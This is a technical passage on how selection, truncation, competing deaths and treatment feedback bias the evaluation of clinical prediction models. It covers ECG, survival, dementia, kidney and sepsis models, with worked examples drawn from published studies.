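For the first test on real patients, Schubert and colleagues used emergency-department records from an urban academic hospital. They took three ECG models that other researchers had trained on large collections of tracings, and fine-tuned them on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. The AUROC among catheterised patients was 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 42,671 patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The AUROC for a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores had fewer events.

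The second test compared training targets, using data from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had their coronary arteries examined. The researchers trained a separate model for each form of the syndrome, then applied the models to the emergency patients without further training. The table shows the models' AUROCs.

| Training target | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | Cardiac event, catheterised patients | Cardiac event, untested patients |
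|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (a blocked artery) | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Unstable angina is reduced blood flow without detectable damage to the heart muscle, and the ECG may be normal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest unstable-angina scores had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. For the occlusion model, the share rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome combined the two patterns, with high risk at both ends of its scale. It was the best of the five at predicting stents and bypasses in catheterised patients, so a hospital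 that chose a model on that basis would have picked one that was almost useless for everyone else.

The main weakness of the first test is that it uses a different outcome for untested patients. Nobody knows which of them had blocked arteries, so the researchers used cardiac events as a substitute. Some patients with a missed blockage have no event within 30 days, and other patients have an event for a different reason. For instance, very ill patients whom doctors considered too frail for catheterisation might have had low scores and died of something else.

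To address this, Schubert and colleagues repeated the test with two other outcomes, death and cardiac events with raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). For death, all three models were again below chance, at 0.387 to 0.442. For events with raised troponin, two were below chance and one was close to it. They also tested the Chongqing models on the same outcome, cardiac events, in both groups of patients (middle column of the table). The unstable-angina model still did worse among untested patients, but it was already below chance among catheterised ones, so part of its failure has another cause. One possible cause is that a high score for unstable angina partly means "not a heart attack", which would predict fewer cardiac events in any group.

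The researchers do not report this check for the three models in the first test, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.740–0.770 to 0.381–0.478 comes from selective testing. They also note that cardiac events may mean different things in the two groups, since catheterised patients often receive treatment. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a model's ranking, and the real data are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others. Whatever the cause, the AUROC among catheterised patients was a poor guide to how well the models would rank untested patients.

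Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing targets that are detectable from the inputs, such as occlusion for an ECG model, or adding the missing inputs, such as symptoms and blood tests. They expect a similar problem with mammograms. Some early breast cancers produce visible specks of calcium, but invasive lobular cancers can be invisible on the image and are then found through other scans or symptoms.

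### Calibration after several stages of selection

Many systems select cases more than once. A search engine may score thousands of advertisements for relevance, filter them, and then hold an auction among those left. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied such a system at Microsoft. They had relevance labels for samples of advertisements at every stage, including ones that users never saw, so their data allow a check that is impossible with bail data.

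The model was well calibrated when it produced its scores. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and outcomes in bands of similar scores, was 1.6 percentage points in one region and 1.9 in another. After the filter, the errors were 7.8 and 8.1 points, although the model had not changed. To find out why, Somani and colleagues divided the average error among the surviving advertisements into three parts. Let r be the average of outcome minus score within a band before the filter, and p the share of advertisements in that band. Let r′ and p′ be the same quantities after it. Then

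average error after the filter = sum of p × r + sum of (p′ − p) × r + sum of p′ × (r′ − r).

The first sum is inherited error, which existed before the filter. The second is composition shift, which occurs when the filter keeps more advertisements from bands where the model was already wrong. The third is residual shift, which occurs when the advertisements the filter keeps are relevant more often or less often than others with similar scores. Suppose 60 of 100 advertisements with a score of 0.6 are relevant. If the filter keeps 40 of them and 20 of those are relevant, the relevant share falls from 60% to 50%, and the residual shift in that band is −10 points.

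| | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| Region 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

A calibrated score stays calibrated if the filter that determines which outcomes are recorded uses only the score and chance, the condition the Begg–Greenes correction requires. Calibration can fail when the filter also uses other information related to the outcome, as when doctors test a patient because of pain. Somani and colleagues checked this by simulating filters on public advertising records from the company Criteo. When the filter used the same information as the score, the average error changed by less than 1 point. When it also used information withheld from the score, the error rose or fell by 7 to 8 points, depending on which advertisements the filter favoured. Nearly all the error was residual shift, so retraining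 the model on unfiltered advertisements would not have removed it.

The proposed remedy is to recalibrate the scores on cases that have passed the filter. In a 20-day randomised trial, this reduced the calibration error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer advertisements, respectively, and users clicked on a larger share of them. The correction needs refitting whenever the filter changes. It also needs refitting because the corrected scores change which advertisements pass later stages.

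Recalibration of this kind would not fix the heart models. It changes the probability attached to each score but never ranks a lower score above a higher one, so a model that ranks untested patients backwards would still do so. Hospitals and courts would also struggle to diagnose the problem, because that requires outcomes from before the selection, and they have none for untested patients or defendants who were not released.

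## When deaths remove people from the data

A hospital can fill gaps in its outcome records by testing more patients, but it cannot test patients who have died. Suppose researchers want to know how well a model predicts dementia in people aged 85 and over. Deaths can distort their results in three ways.

- Left truncation: some people die before they can enter the data. For example, a study that recruits at memory clinics misses anyone who dies while waiting for an appointment.
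- Selective mortality: people who live to 85 differ from those who died younger, and the difference may be larger among men than among women.
- Competing risk: some people enter the data and then die of something else, after which they can no longer develop dementia.

### Left truncation and immortal time

Several large cancer databases link patients' medical records to genetic tests of their tumours. Patients enter the database when they have the test, which may be months or years after diagnosis. The time between diagnosis and test is called immortal time, because nobody in the database can have died during it. Patients who died before being tested are missing, so survival measured from diagnosis looks longer than it is.

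The usual correction is delayed-entry analysis, which counts patients as at risk of death only from the date of their test. Suppose that 1,000 people have a cancer that kills 20% of the remaining patients each year, so that 64% survive two years. Doctors test 500 of them at diagnosis and the other 500 a year later, if they are still alive. By then 100 of the second group have died, so the database of tested patients contains 900 people, of whom 640, or 71%, survive two years. A delayed-entry analysis leaves the late-tested patients out of the first year. There are then 100 deaths among 500 patients in the first year and 160 among 800 in the second, which gives the correct two-year survival of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

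This works because patients tested late have the same risk in the second year as everyone else. Suppose instead that doctors test only the 100 of the 400 survivors whose cancer has returned, and that half of them die in the second year. The database then has 80 + 50 = 130 deaths among 500 patients in that year, or 26%, and the delayed-entry estimate of two-year survival is 0.8 × 0.74 = 59%. This is too low because the 300 patients who were doing well were never tested and so are missing from the database.

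Kehl, Schrag and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing*, looked for this pattern in 4,777 patients with five types of cancer at one US institution. They used a version of Kendall's τ, which is zero if the time to testing is unrelated to survival and negative if patients tested later die sooner. It was −0.18 overall, with a confidence interval of −0.21 to −0.15. It was also negative for patients diagnosed at stages I, II and III, but close to zero (0.01) at stage IV, when the cancer has already spread. We would expect this difference if doctors often order the test after a relapse. Kehl and colleagues recommend measuring this association before relying on a delayed-entry analysis.

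Researchers still use the method in genomic cohorts. *CBFB mutations predict endocrine therapy benefit in estrogen receptor–positive breast cancer* combines it with a second analysis restricted to treatment that began after the genetic test. Restricting an analysis this way avoids immortal time, but Kehl and colleagues warn that it can over-represent patients whom doctors considered high-risk.

*Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* (Sondhi, 2022) shows that delayed-entry analysis can work even if the time of testing is related to survival overall, as long as the two are unrelated among patients with the same recorded traits. Analysts can then weight the patients so that their traits match those in a second database that does not require a test. Among 1,256 patients with metastatic prostate cancer, this weighting reduced the estimated median survival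 from 17.8 to 16.5 months.

Before adjustment for traits, each month's delay in testing was associated with a 1% higher death rate (interval 0% to 2%). After adjustment, the association was about zero (interval −1% to 1%). The intervals overlap heavily, so they are weak evidence that the recorded traits explained the association. Sondhi also notes that a patient's disease may worsen after treatment starts, prompting a test and making death more likely, and traits recorded at the start would not capture this.

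A simpler option is landmark analysis, which starts everyone's follow-up at a fixed time and excludes those who died earlier. Weymann, Krebs and Regier (2024), in *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine*, object that it discards data and that its results can depend heavily on the chosen time. It also changes the estimand to survival among people who have already lived that long, which is sometimes the right estimand. *Prognostic Value of 48-h Biomarker Changes in Sepsis Mortality* tests whether changes in blood measurements over 48 hours predict death. The main analysis leaves out 14 patients who died before the second measurement, and further analyses add them back with the best and worst possible values. Those 14 patients are outside the predictor's target population if doctors will use it only at 48 hours, but they matter if a hospital wants to know how many sepsis deaths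 it could help prevent.

### A truncated test set can favour the worse model

Like biased recruitment, left truncation affects the test data as well as the training data. McGough, Incerti and colleagues (2021) measured its effect on prediction models in *Penalized regression for left‐truncated and right‐censored survival data*. They simulated patients based on a lung cancer database, then trained one model with a correction for delayed entry and one without. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers could also test the models on a complete sample that included people who had died before entry.

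They measured ranking with the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival data. It is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first.

| Test data | C-index without correction | C-index with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients who entered the database | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All simulated patients | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Real patients in the database | 0.663 | 0.600 |

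The uncorrected model appeared to rank patients better on the truncated test set, but the two models ranked patients equally well on the complete sample. The uncorrected model also predicted survival probabilities that were too high, while the corrected model's predictions were close to the truth, at least when there were few inputs.

The year of diagnosis explains much of the difference in the real data, which came from 4,429 patients with stage IV lung cancer. Patients diagnosed before genetic tests were widely available had to live for years to get one, so those in the database were mostly long survivors. The uncorrected model therefore treated a recent diagnosis as a sign of high risk. This helped it rank other patients in the same database but would be misleading for new patients. The correction reversed the association. However, the corrected model was also poorly calibrated on the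 real patients, especially those with a good outlook.

McGough and colleagues recommend reporting calibration as well as the C-index. The calibration check helps only if the observed survival is also corrected for delayed entry. Otherwise, the missing early deaths would inflate both predicted and observed survival.

In *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study when a Cox model can learn the true risks from truncated data. The Cox model multiplies a baseline death rate by a factor that depends on a person's traits. To correct for truncation, they divide the probability of each recorded outcome by that person's probability of entering the data. They prove that if the baseline rate is known, for instance from a complete disease registry, a standard training method converges to the true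 effects of the traits.

This can fail if the baseline rate is unknown. Suppose a data set contains only people who died within a year, with deaths spread evenly over the year. The data would look the same whether 10% or 90% of the population had died that year, so no method could recover the death rate from them. Zilberstein and colleagues also show that training can converge to a wrong answer even when the data determine the right one.

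They tested the correction on four medical data sets, using real patients' traits but simulated survival times. The ordinary model's error grew rapidly as truncation became more severe, while the corrected model's estimates stayed close to the true risks. The correction also improved neural networks. But it requires knowing the rule that relates a patient's chance of entering the data to survival time, and a doctor's decision to test a patient who is getting worse does not follow such a rule. *Targeted learning of heterogeneous treatment effect curves* (2026), which estimates treatment effects from truncated data, makes the same assumption as Sondhi, that entry time is unrelated to survival among patients with the same recorded traits.

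### Survivors who differ from those who died

A study that enrols everyone at age 50 and loses people only through death can still find a false difference between groups in old age. *Evaluation of Selective Survival and Sex/Gender Differences in Dementia Incidence* (Shaw, Hayes-Larson and colleagues, 2021) examined this with a simulation. The paper is an epidemiological study of how often men and women develop dementia, and it did not test a prediction model.

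Some studies find that women over 85 develop dementia more often than men of the same age, while others find no difference. Shaw and colleagues simulated 100,000 people from age 50 to 95, using death rates from US records and assuming that sex had no effect on dementia. Each person had a hidden trait, which could represent childhood disadvantage or genetic risk. Higher values worsened cognition and, in some versions of the simulation, raised the death rate. At age 50 the trait was equally common in men and women.

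The table shows the rate of new dementia cases in women divided by the rate in men, averaged over 1,000 simulations. The true ratio is 1. In the moderate versions, an increase of one standard deviation in the trait doubled the death rate. In the strong versions, the same increase multiplied the death rate by 3.5 and had a larger effect on cognition.

| Effect of the hidden trait on death | Ages 85–89 | Ages 90–94 |
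|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moderate, in both sexes | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Strong, in both sexes | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Moderate, in men only | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Strong, in men only | 1.20 | 1.22 |

When the trait raised mortality only among men, the men who reached old age mostly had low values of it, and so had better cognition. In one simulation of the moderate version, the average value at age 95 was −1.94 for men and −0.02 for women. When the trait affected both sexes, the averages were −2.05 for men and −1.94 for women. Male and female survivors were then similar to each other, though both were very different from the people who had died. Survival is a collider in both cases, since sex and the trait both affect it, but the bias was noticeable only when the trait's effect on survival differed between the sexes.

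Selective mortality could therefore explain the whole difference seen in some studies, but only if a trait affects men's survival much more than women's. Shaw and colleagues suggest cardiovascular disease as a candidate, because it kills men at two to six times the rate of women and shares risk factors with dementia. The difference is also uncertain, since the ratio at ages 85 to 89 in the study they used for comparison was 1.27, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.69.

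The same process could affect a test of how well a dementia model works for each sex. Suppose a model ignores sex and the hidden trait and predicts a 10% risk, the correct average, for everyone aged 85 to 89. If half of these people are women and their rate is 1.15 times the men's, about 10.7% of the women and 9.3% of the men will develop dementia. In a clinic that treats people of this age, the model would therefore underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's, and adding sex to the model would correct this. But the difference would not show that being female causes dementia. The correction could become outdated if fewer men died of heart disease in middle age, because male and female survivors would then be more alike.

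Selective mortality could also change how well a model ranks people. In the simulation described above, the trait's standard deviation at age 95 was 0.66 among men and 0.99 among women. Because the trait varied less among men, a model that used it would tend to have a lower C-index for them, even if the trait affected dementia equally in both sexes.

Few studies have tested these effects on prediction models. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) notes that little research on fairness deals with incomplete follow-up. Studies do report results by group. For instance, the survival model in *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) had a C-index of 0.830 for people aged 70 or under and 0.760 for older people. Selective mortality could contribute to this gap, but older people's outcomes could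 also be harder to predict, and the two figures alone cannot separate these explanations. Shaw and colleagues recommend recording traits likely to affect both survival and dementia, and using simulations to estimate how much unrecorded traits could matter.

### Deaths before the predicted event

Survival models normally treat people whose follow-up ends early, for example because they move away, as censored. This means that they had not had the event when last seen but could still have it later. Many researchers also treat people who die of other causes as censored, although the dead can't have the event later. This in effect assumes that they would have gone on to have the event at the same rate as similar people who stayed alive.

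Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove how large the resulting error is. Let F be the predicted risk by time t when deaths count as censoring, and R the true risk in a world where people also die of other causes. Then

Among people who would otherwise have had the predicted event by time t, the chance that a competing event comes first is (F − R) ÷ F.

The error is never negative, so treating deaths as censoring always overestimates the risk unless there are no competing events.

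Suppose that people have a heart attack at a rate, or hazard, of 0.02 a year, and die of other causes at a rate of d a year. Over ten years,

F = 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10)

R = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + d) × (1 − e^(−(0.02 + d) × 10)).

The first formula does not contain d, so the model predicts the same risk for healthy and frail people.

| | Death rate 0.01 a year | Death rate 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, deaths treated as censoring | 18.1% | 18.1% |
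| True risk | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Overestimate, as a share of the prediction | 4.7% | 20.7% |

A frail person's chance of dying before having a heart attack is 36% over the ten years. This is a different measure from the 20.7%, and it includes many people who would not have had a heart attack in that time anyway.

The model overestimates risk more for groups with higher death rates. More complex models do not avoid this error. Jeanselme and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each of 25 simulated data sets of 30,000 people, treating deaths either as competing events or as censoring. The overestimates were close to the theoretical values for both neural networks and simpler models.

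The error should also grow over time as more people die of other causes. In the example with a death rate of 0.05, the overestimate is only 2.5% of the prediction after one year.

### Results from the Framingham study

Jeanselme and colleagues then predicted cardiovascular disease in 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study, who were followed for over 20 years. They treated death from other causes as the competing event. The table shows how much the Brier score changed when the models took competing deaths into account. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, so a negative change is an improvement.

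| Model | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Fine–Gray | −0.013 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| DeSurv | +0.003 | −0.013 | −0.040 |
| DeepHit | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Fine–Gray, compared with Cox | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Only DeSurv showed the expected pattern of larger gains at longer horizons. For Neural Fine–Gray, the most accurate model, the gain was largest at one year and had disappeared by ten. Deaths from other causes can't easily explain this, because they made up only about 6% of the recorded outcomes in the first year, compared with 31% over ten years. The one-year gain may instead come from differences in how the two versions of the network were trained.

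The comparison between groups used only this model. Among people aged 50 or over, who were more than twice as likely to die of other causes as younger people, the Brier score improved by 0.022 at one year, 0.004 at five years and 0.001 at ten. The standard deviations across five test samples were 0.011, 0.004 and 0.003, so the last two gains are no larger than the variation between samples. The difference in gains between men and women was also small and uncertain. These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence about how much unfairness the error causes in practice.

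A small change in predicted risk can still affect treatment if it moves people across a threshold. US guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. Using the model that accounts for competing deaths would spare 1.8% of the population unnecessary treatment, but the share of patients who went untreated despite being at risk would rise by 0.2%. Ignoring competing deaths added 3.5 times as much overtreatment for men as for women.

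### Tests that make the same mistake

An evaluation can fail to detect this overestimate if it also treats deaths as censoring. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die of other causes in the first year, and 8 of the remaining 80 have kidney failure in the second. The Kaplan–Meier method, which treats deaths as censoring, gives an observed risk of 8 ÷ 80 = 10%. The Aalen–Johansen method, which counts deaths as competing events, gives 8 ÷ 100 = 8%. A model that predicts 10% therefore looks perfectly calibrated under the Kaplan–Meier method, even though only 8% of the patients had kidney failure.

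*Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease* notes that researchers typically validate models under the same assumptions they used to develop them. *External validation of four dementia prediction models* found that none of the four models accounted for deaths from other causes, which inflated their predictions. The more recent *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* used Kaplan–Meier estimates as the observed risks for its Cox-based models.

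The error is largest for people who are old or have several illnesses. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* that recommended tools overestimate these people's risk of cardiovascular disease. *Competing Risks of Coronary Heart Disease Mortality versus Other Causes of Death* describes a study of 360,443 New Zealanders aged 65 or over, in which standard Cox models overestimated five-year risk by around 1% overall but by 5% to 6% in the highest-risk tenths.

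In *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity*, Walker, Carrero and colleagues (2025) examined an equation that doctors use to decide which patients with kidney disease need a specialist. In their Stockholm data, 34% of the patients with at least two other long-term conditions died within five years, compared with 11% of the rest. The Kaplan–Meier method overestimated the risk of kidney failure, most clearly in patients with other conditions and in those with high predicted risks.

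The researchers then built a new model that accounted for deaths and tested it on UK volunteers. Among those with other conditions, the ratio of observed to predicted kidney failures improved from 1.75 with the old equation to 0.98. But accounting for deaths lowers predicted risks, and the old equation's were already too low in this group, so the improvement must come mostly from refitting the equation to new data. Among volunteers without other conditions, the new model predicted too many kidney failures, with a ratio of 0.79.

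### Which risk to predict

Both figures in the heart-attack example can be correct because they measure different risks. The 14.4% is frail people's heart-attack risk given that they may die of something else first. The 18.1% is the risk they would have if nothing else could kill them, provided that deaths from other causes are unrelated to heart-attack risk among people with the same recorded traits.

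A patient deciding whether to take a drug for ten years, or a health service planning how many dialysis machines to buy, needs the first kind of risk, the real-world risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to validation, states that an evaluation of real-world predictions must account for competing events. The second kind is more useful for studying whether a disease process differs between groups. In the example, the healthy and frail groups have the same heart-attack rate, and comparing their real-world risks would hide this.

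The choice also affects fairness. If a clinic offered preventive treatment to everyone with a real-world risk above 15%, it would include the healthy group, at 17.3%, and exclude the frail one, at 14.4%. This could be reasonable if frail patients would gain less from the treatment. But if their death rate is high because of poverty or poor medical care, they would lose preventive treatment because of an existing disadvantage. Using the other kind of risk would treat the groups equally, but it would also give more drugs to people who will die of something else before they can benefit.

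The risk without other deaths is also harder to verify, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the people who died. Smoking, for example, causes both heart attacks and fatal cancers. If the data do not record smoking, the people who die of cancer would have had more heart attacks than survivors with similar records, and treating their deaths as censoring underestimates the risk they would have faced.

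## When the data already contain the effects of treatment or of the model

When a hospital treats patients because a model flagged them, the treatment changes the outcomes that analysts later use to judge the model. Post-treatment bias is error from adjusting for, selecting on or predicting from something that the treatment, the model or the group difference under study has already changed. The records are often complete, with a score and an outcome for every patient, but the outcome is partly a result of the score.

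### Treatment that hides correct predictions

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others would fall ill. Doctors give every flagged patient a drug that halves the risk.

| | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
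| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns. The better the drug works, the worse the model looks, and if the drug prevented every case, both measures would be zero. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned of this in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect with a published hospital model. They altered the records to simulate doctors treating more of the flagged patients and preventing some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUROC fell steeply as treatment became more frequent and effective. In a separate simulation, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points made the observed sensitivity about 40% too low and the positive predictive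 value about 65% too low.

They also derived a correction. Let E be the change that the model has caused in the share of all patients who fall ill. Then

positive predictive value without the model = observed value − E ÷ share of patients flagged

sensitivity without the model = 1 − (share of all patients who are unflagged and fall ill) ÷ (share of all patients who fall ill − E).

In the example, the drug lowers risk by 30 percentage points in a tenth of the patients, so E is −3 points. The positive predictive value is 30% + 3% ÷ 10% = 60%, and the sensitivity is 1 − 9% ÷ 15% = 40%. If doctors already treated some patients before the model was in use, E is the effect on those treated afterwards, multiplied by their share of all patients, minus the same product for the earlier period.

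The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate of the drug's effect. Analysts who thought that the drug lowered the risk by 20 percentage points would get a positive predictive value of 50% and a sensitivity of 36%. The correction also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. If so, the share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, because the model has not changed their care.

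Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the problem worse. Doctors mostly treat the sicker patients, so a model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise its predictions for people whose risk the treatment has just lowered.

Performance without the model is also a different estimand from performance without treatment. A hospital needs to estimate performance without the model if it wants to know whether its alerts still find people whom doctors would otherwise miss. A doctor deciding whether to start a drug needs a model that performs well at predicting the patient's risk without treatment. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) addresses questions like the doctor's, using long-term observational records and treatment strategies that people follow over time.

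A simple version of such an evaluation uses inverse probability weighting. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients have severe symptoms and an untreated risk of 80%, and the other half have mild symptoms and an untreated risk of 40%. Doctors treat 40 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. Among the 50 untreated patients, 8 of the 10 severe cases and 16 of the 40 mild ones fall ill, a rate of 48%. This is below the 60% that would fall ill if nobody were treated, because most of the untreated patients had mild symptoms. Severe cases had a one-in-five chance of going untreated, so each untreated one counts as 5 people. Mild cases had a four-in-five chance, so each untreated one counts as 1.25. The weighted number of ill patients is 8 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 60 out of 100.

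Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give methods of this kind for AUROC and calibration and apply them to heart-disease risk in people not taking statins. The evaluation can be valid even if the prediction model has the wrong form. But it requires records of everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and the data must include some untreated patients of every kind.

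### Retraining on altered outcomes

If the hospital in the example retrains its model, the new version will predict a 30% risk for the patients the old one flagged. A doctor who takes this to be the risk without treatment may stop treating them, which would return their risk to 60%.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated repeated retraining on intensive-care records. They split the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. In the mildest version, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths the model had predicted. The researchers changed those outcomes to survival, retrained the model and chose a threshold to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82, and specificity was 27% instead of 44%.

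This is a large loss for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated low-risk, to represent neglect by falsely reassured staff. If 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die, these settings remove four or five deaths among flagged patients and add about four among unflagged ones. A model that must catch 90% of deaths then has to flag many healthy people to catch the few patients who die despite looking low-risk. This explanation would fit the averages over all the retrainings, in which specificity fell from 60% to 48% when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, but only to 41% when they prevented half.

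The researchers tried two remedies: recording which patients doctors had treated because of a prediction, and dropping those patients. Neither fully restored specificity.

One model can also affect another. In a second simulation, when use of a kidney-injury model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of 404 deaths linked to such injuries disappeared from the data used to train a later mortality model. The mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, though its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a third simulation, in which two models ran at once and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. When treatment prompted by one model changed the measurements that the other had used, the researchers no longer counted the other model's prediction as valid.

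### Harmful models that stay accurate

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on older records predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not get ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. When the hospital retrains the model, the new data include the deaths of patients who were refused ECMO.

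van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model keeps or improves its AUROC. In their main example, a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. A model predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from exactly the people it helped.

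Some invented figures show the effect on the AUROC. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUROC was the average of 58% and 62.5%, or 0.60. After the change, 20 more patients died and the AUROC rose to 0.70.

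The AUROC rises because the gap in survival between the two groups of patients has widened. Only one group's treatment changed, so analysts who know the old policy can work out whether that group did better or worse.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
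| Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The drug example belongs in the last row, where using the model helps patients and the AUROC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUROC fell would be ending a successful programme. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

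They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital bases treatment on it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people whom the treatment does not affect. The model has therefore not improved treatment. In the drug example, the flagged patients' predicted risk of 60% was correct beforehand but twice the actual risk afterwards, because the drug worked. A model that stays calibrated could still help a hospital plan its beds or tell patients what to expect.

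These results come from a deliberately simple setting with one binary trait, one treatment and an earlier policy that was the same for everyone. They also assume that the mix of patients stays constant. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their mix of patients changes, so an AUROC can change for reasons that the table leaves out. The researchers recommend using the table only to judge whether a model already in use may have done harm.

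### Sepsis alerts after doctors have acted

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low scores, such as the Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC of 0.63, might be partly explained by success in preventing illness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found the opposite problem, that this model can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. Its inputs include antibiotics, and doctors often order antibiotics and tests before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis.

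The researchers studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model calculates a new score every 20 minutes. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, because an alert would fire the first time a score passed the threshold. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
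| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Also before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.49 |
| Also before any of these orders | 0.47 |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition. With the earliest cut-off, the model flagged 20% of sepsis cases, compared with 79% when all scores counted. Its positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis (4.9%), so an alert gave the doctors no useful information.

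Moving the cut-off earlier removes the clues from doctors' orders, but it also leaves the model with less data on the patient's condition. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. So more than half of the Epic model's drop could have occurred without any reliance on doctors' orders.

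Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the figures. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. Suppose a useless model's score has a 1% chance of passing the threshold each hour, whatever the patient's condition. The model would flag 5% of patients followed for 5 hours and 58% of those followed for 86. If the analysis used scores from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, some would have had high maximum scores just because the model scored them more times. An AUROC below 0.5 could be a sign of this.

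In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a different sepsis model. They gave each patient without sepsis an artificial end point, copied from the onset time of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis. This raised the AUROC based on patients' highest scores by 0.04 in the Boston data and 0.08 in the Berlin data.

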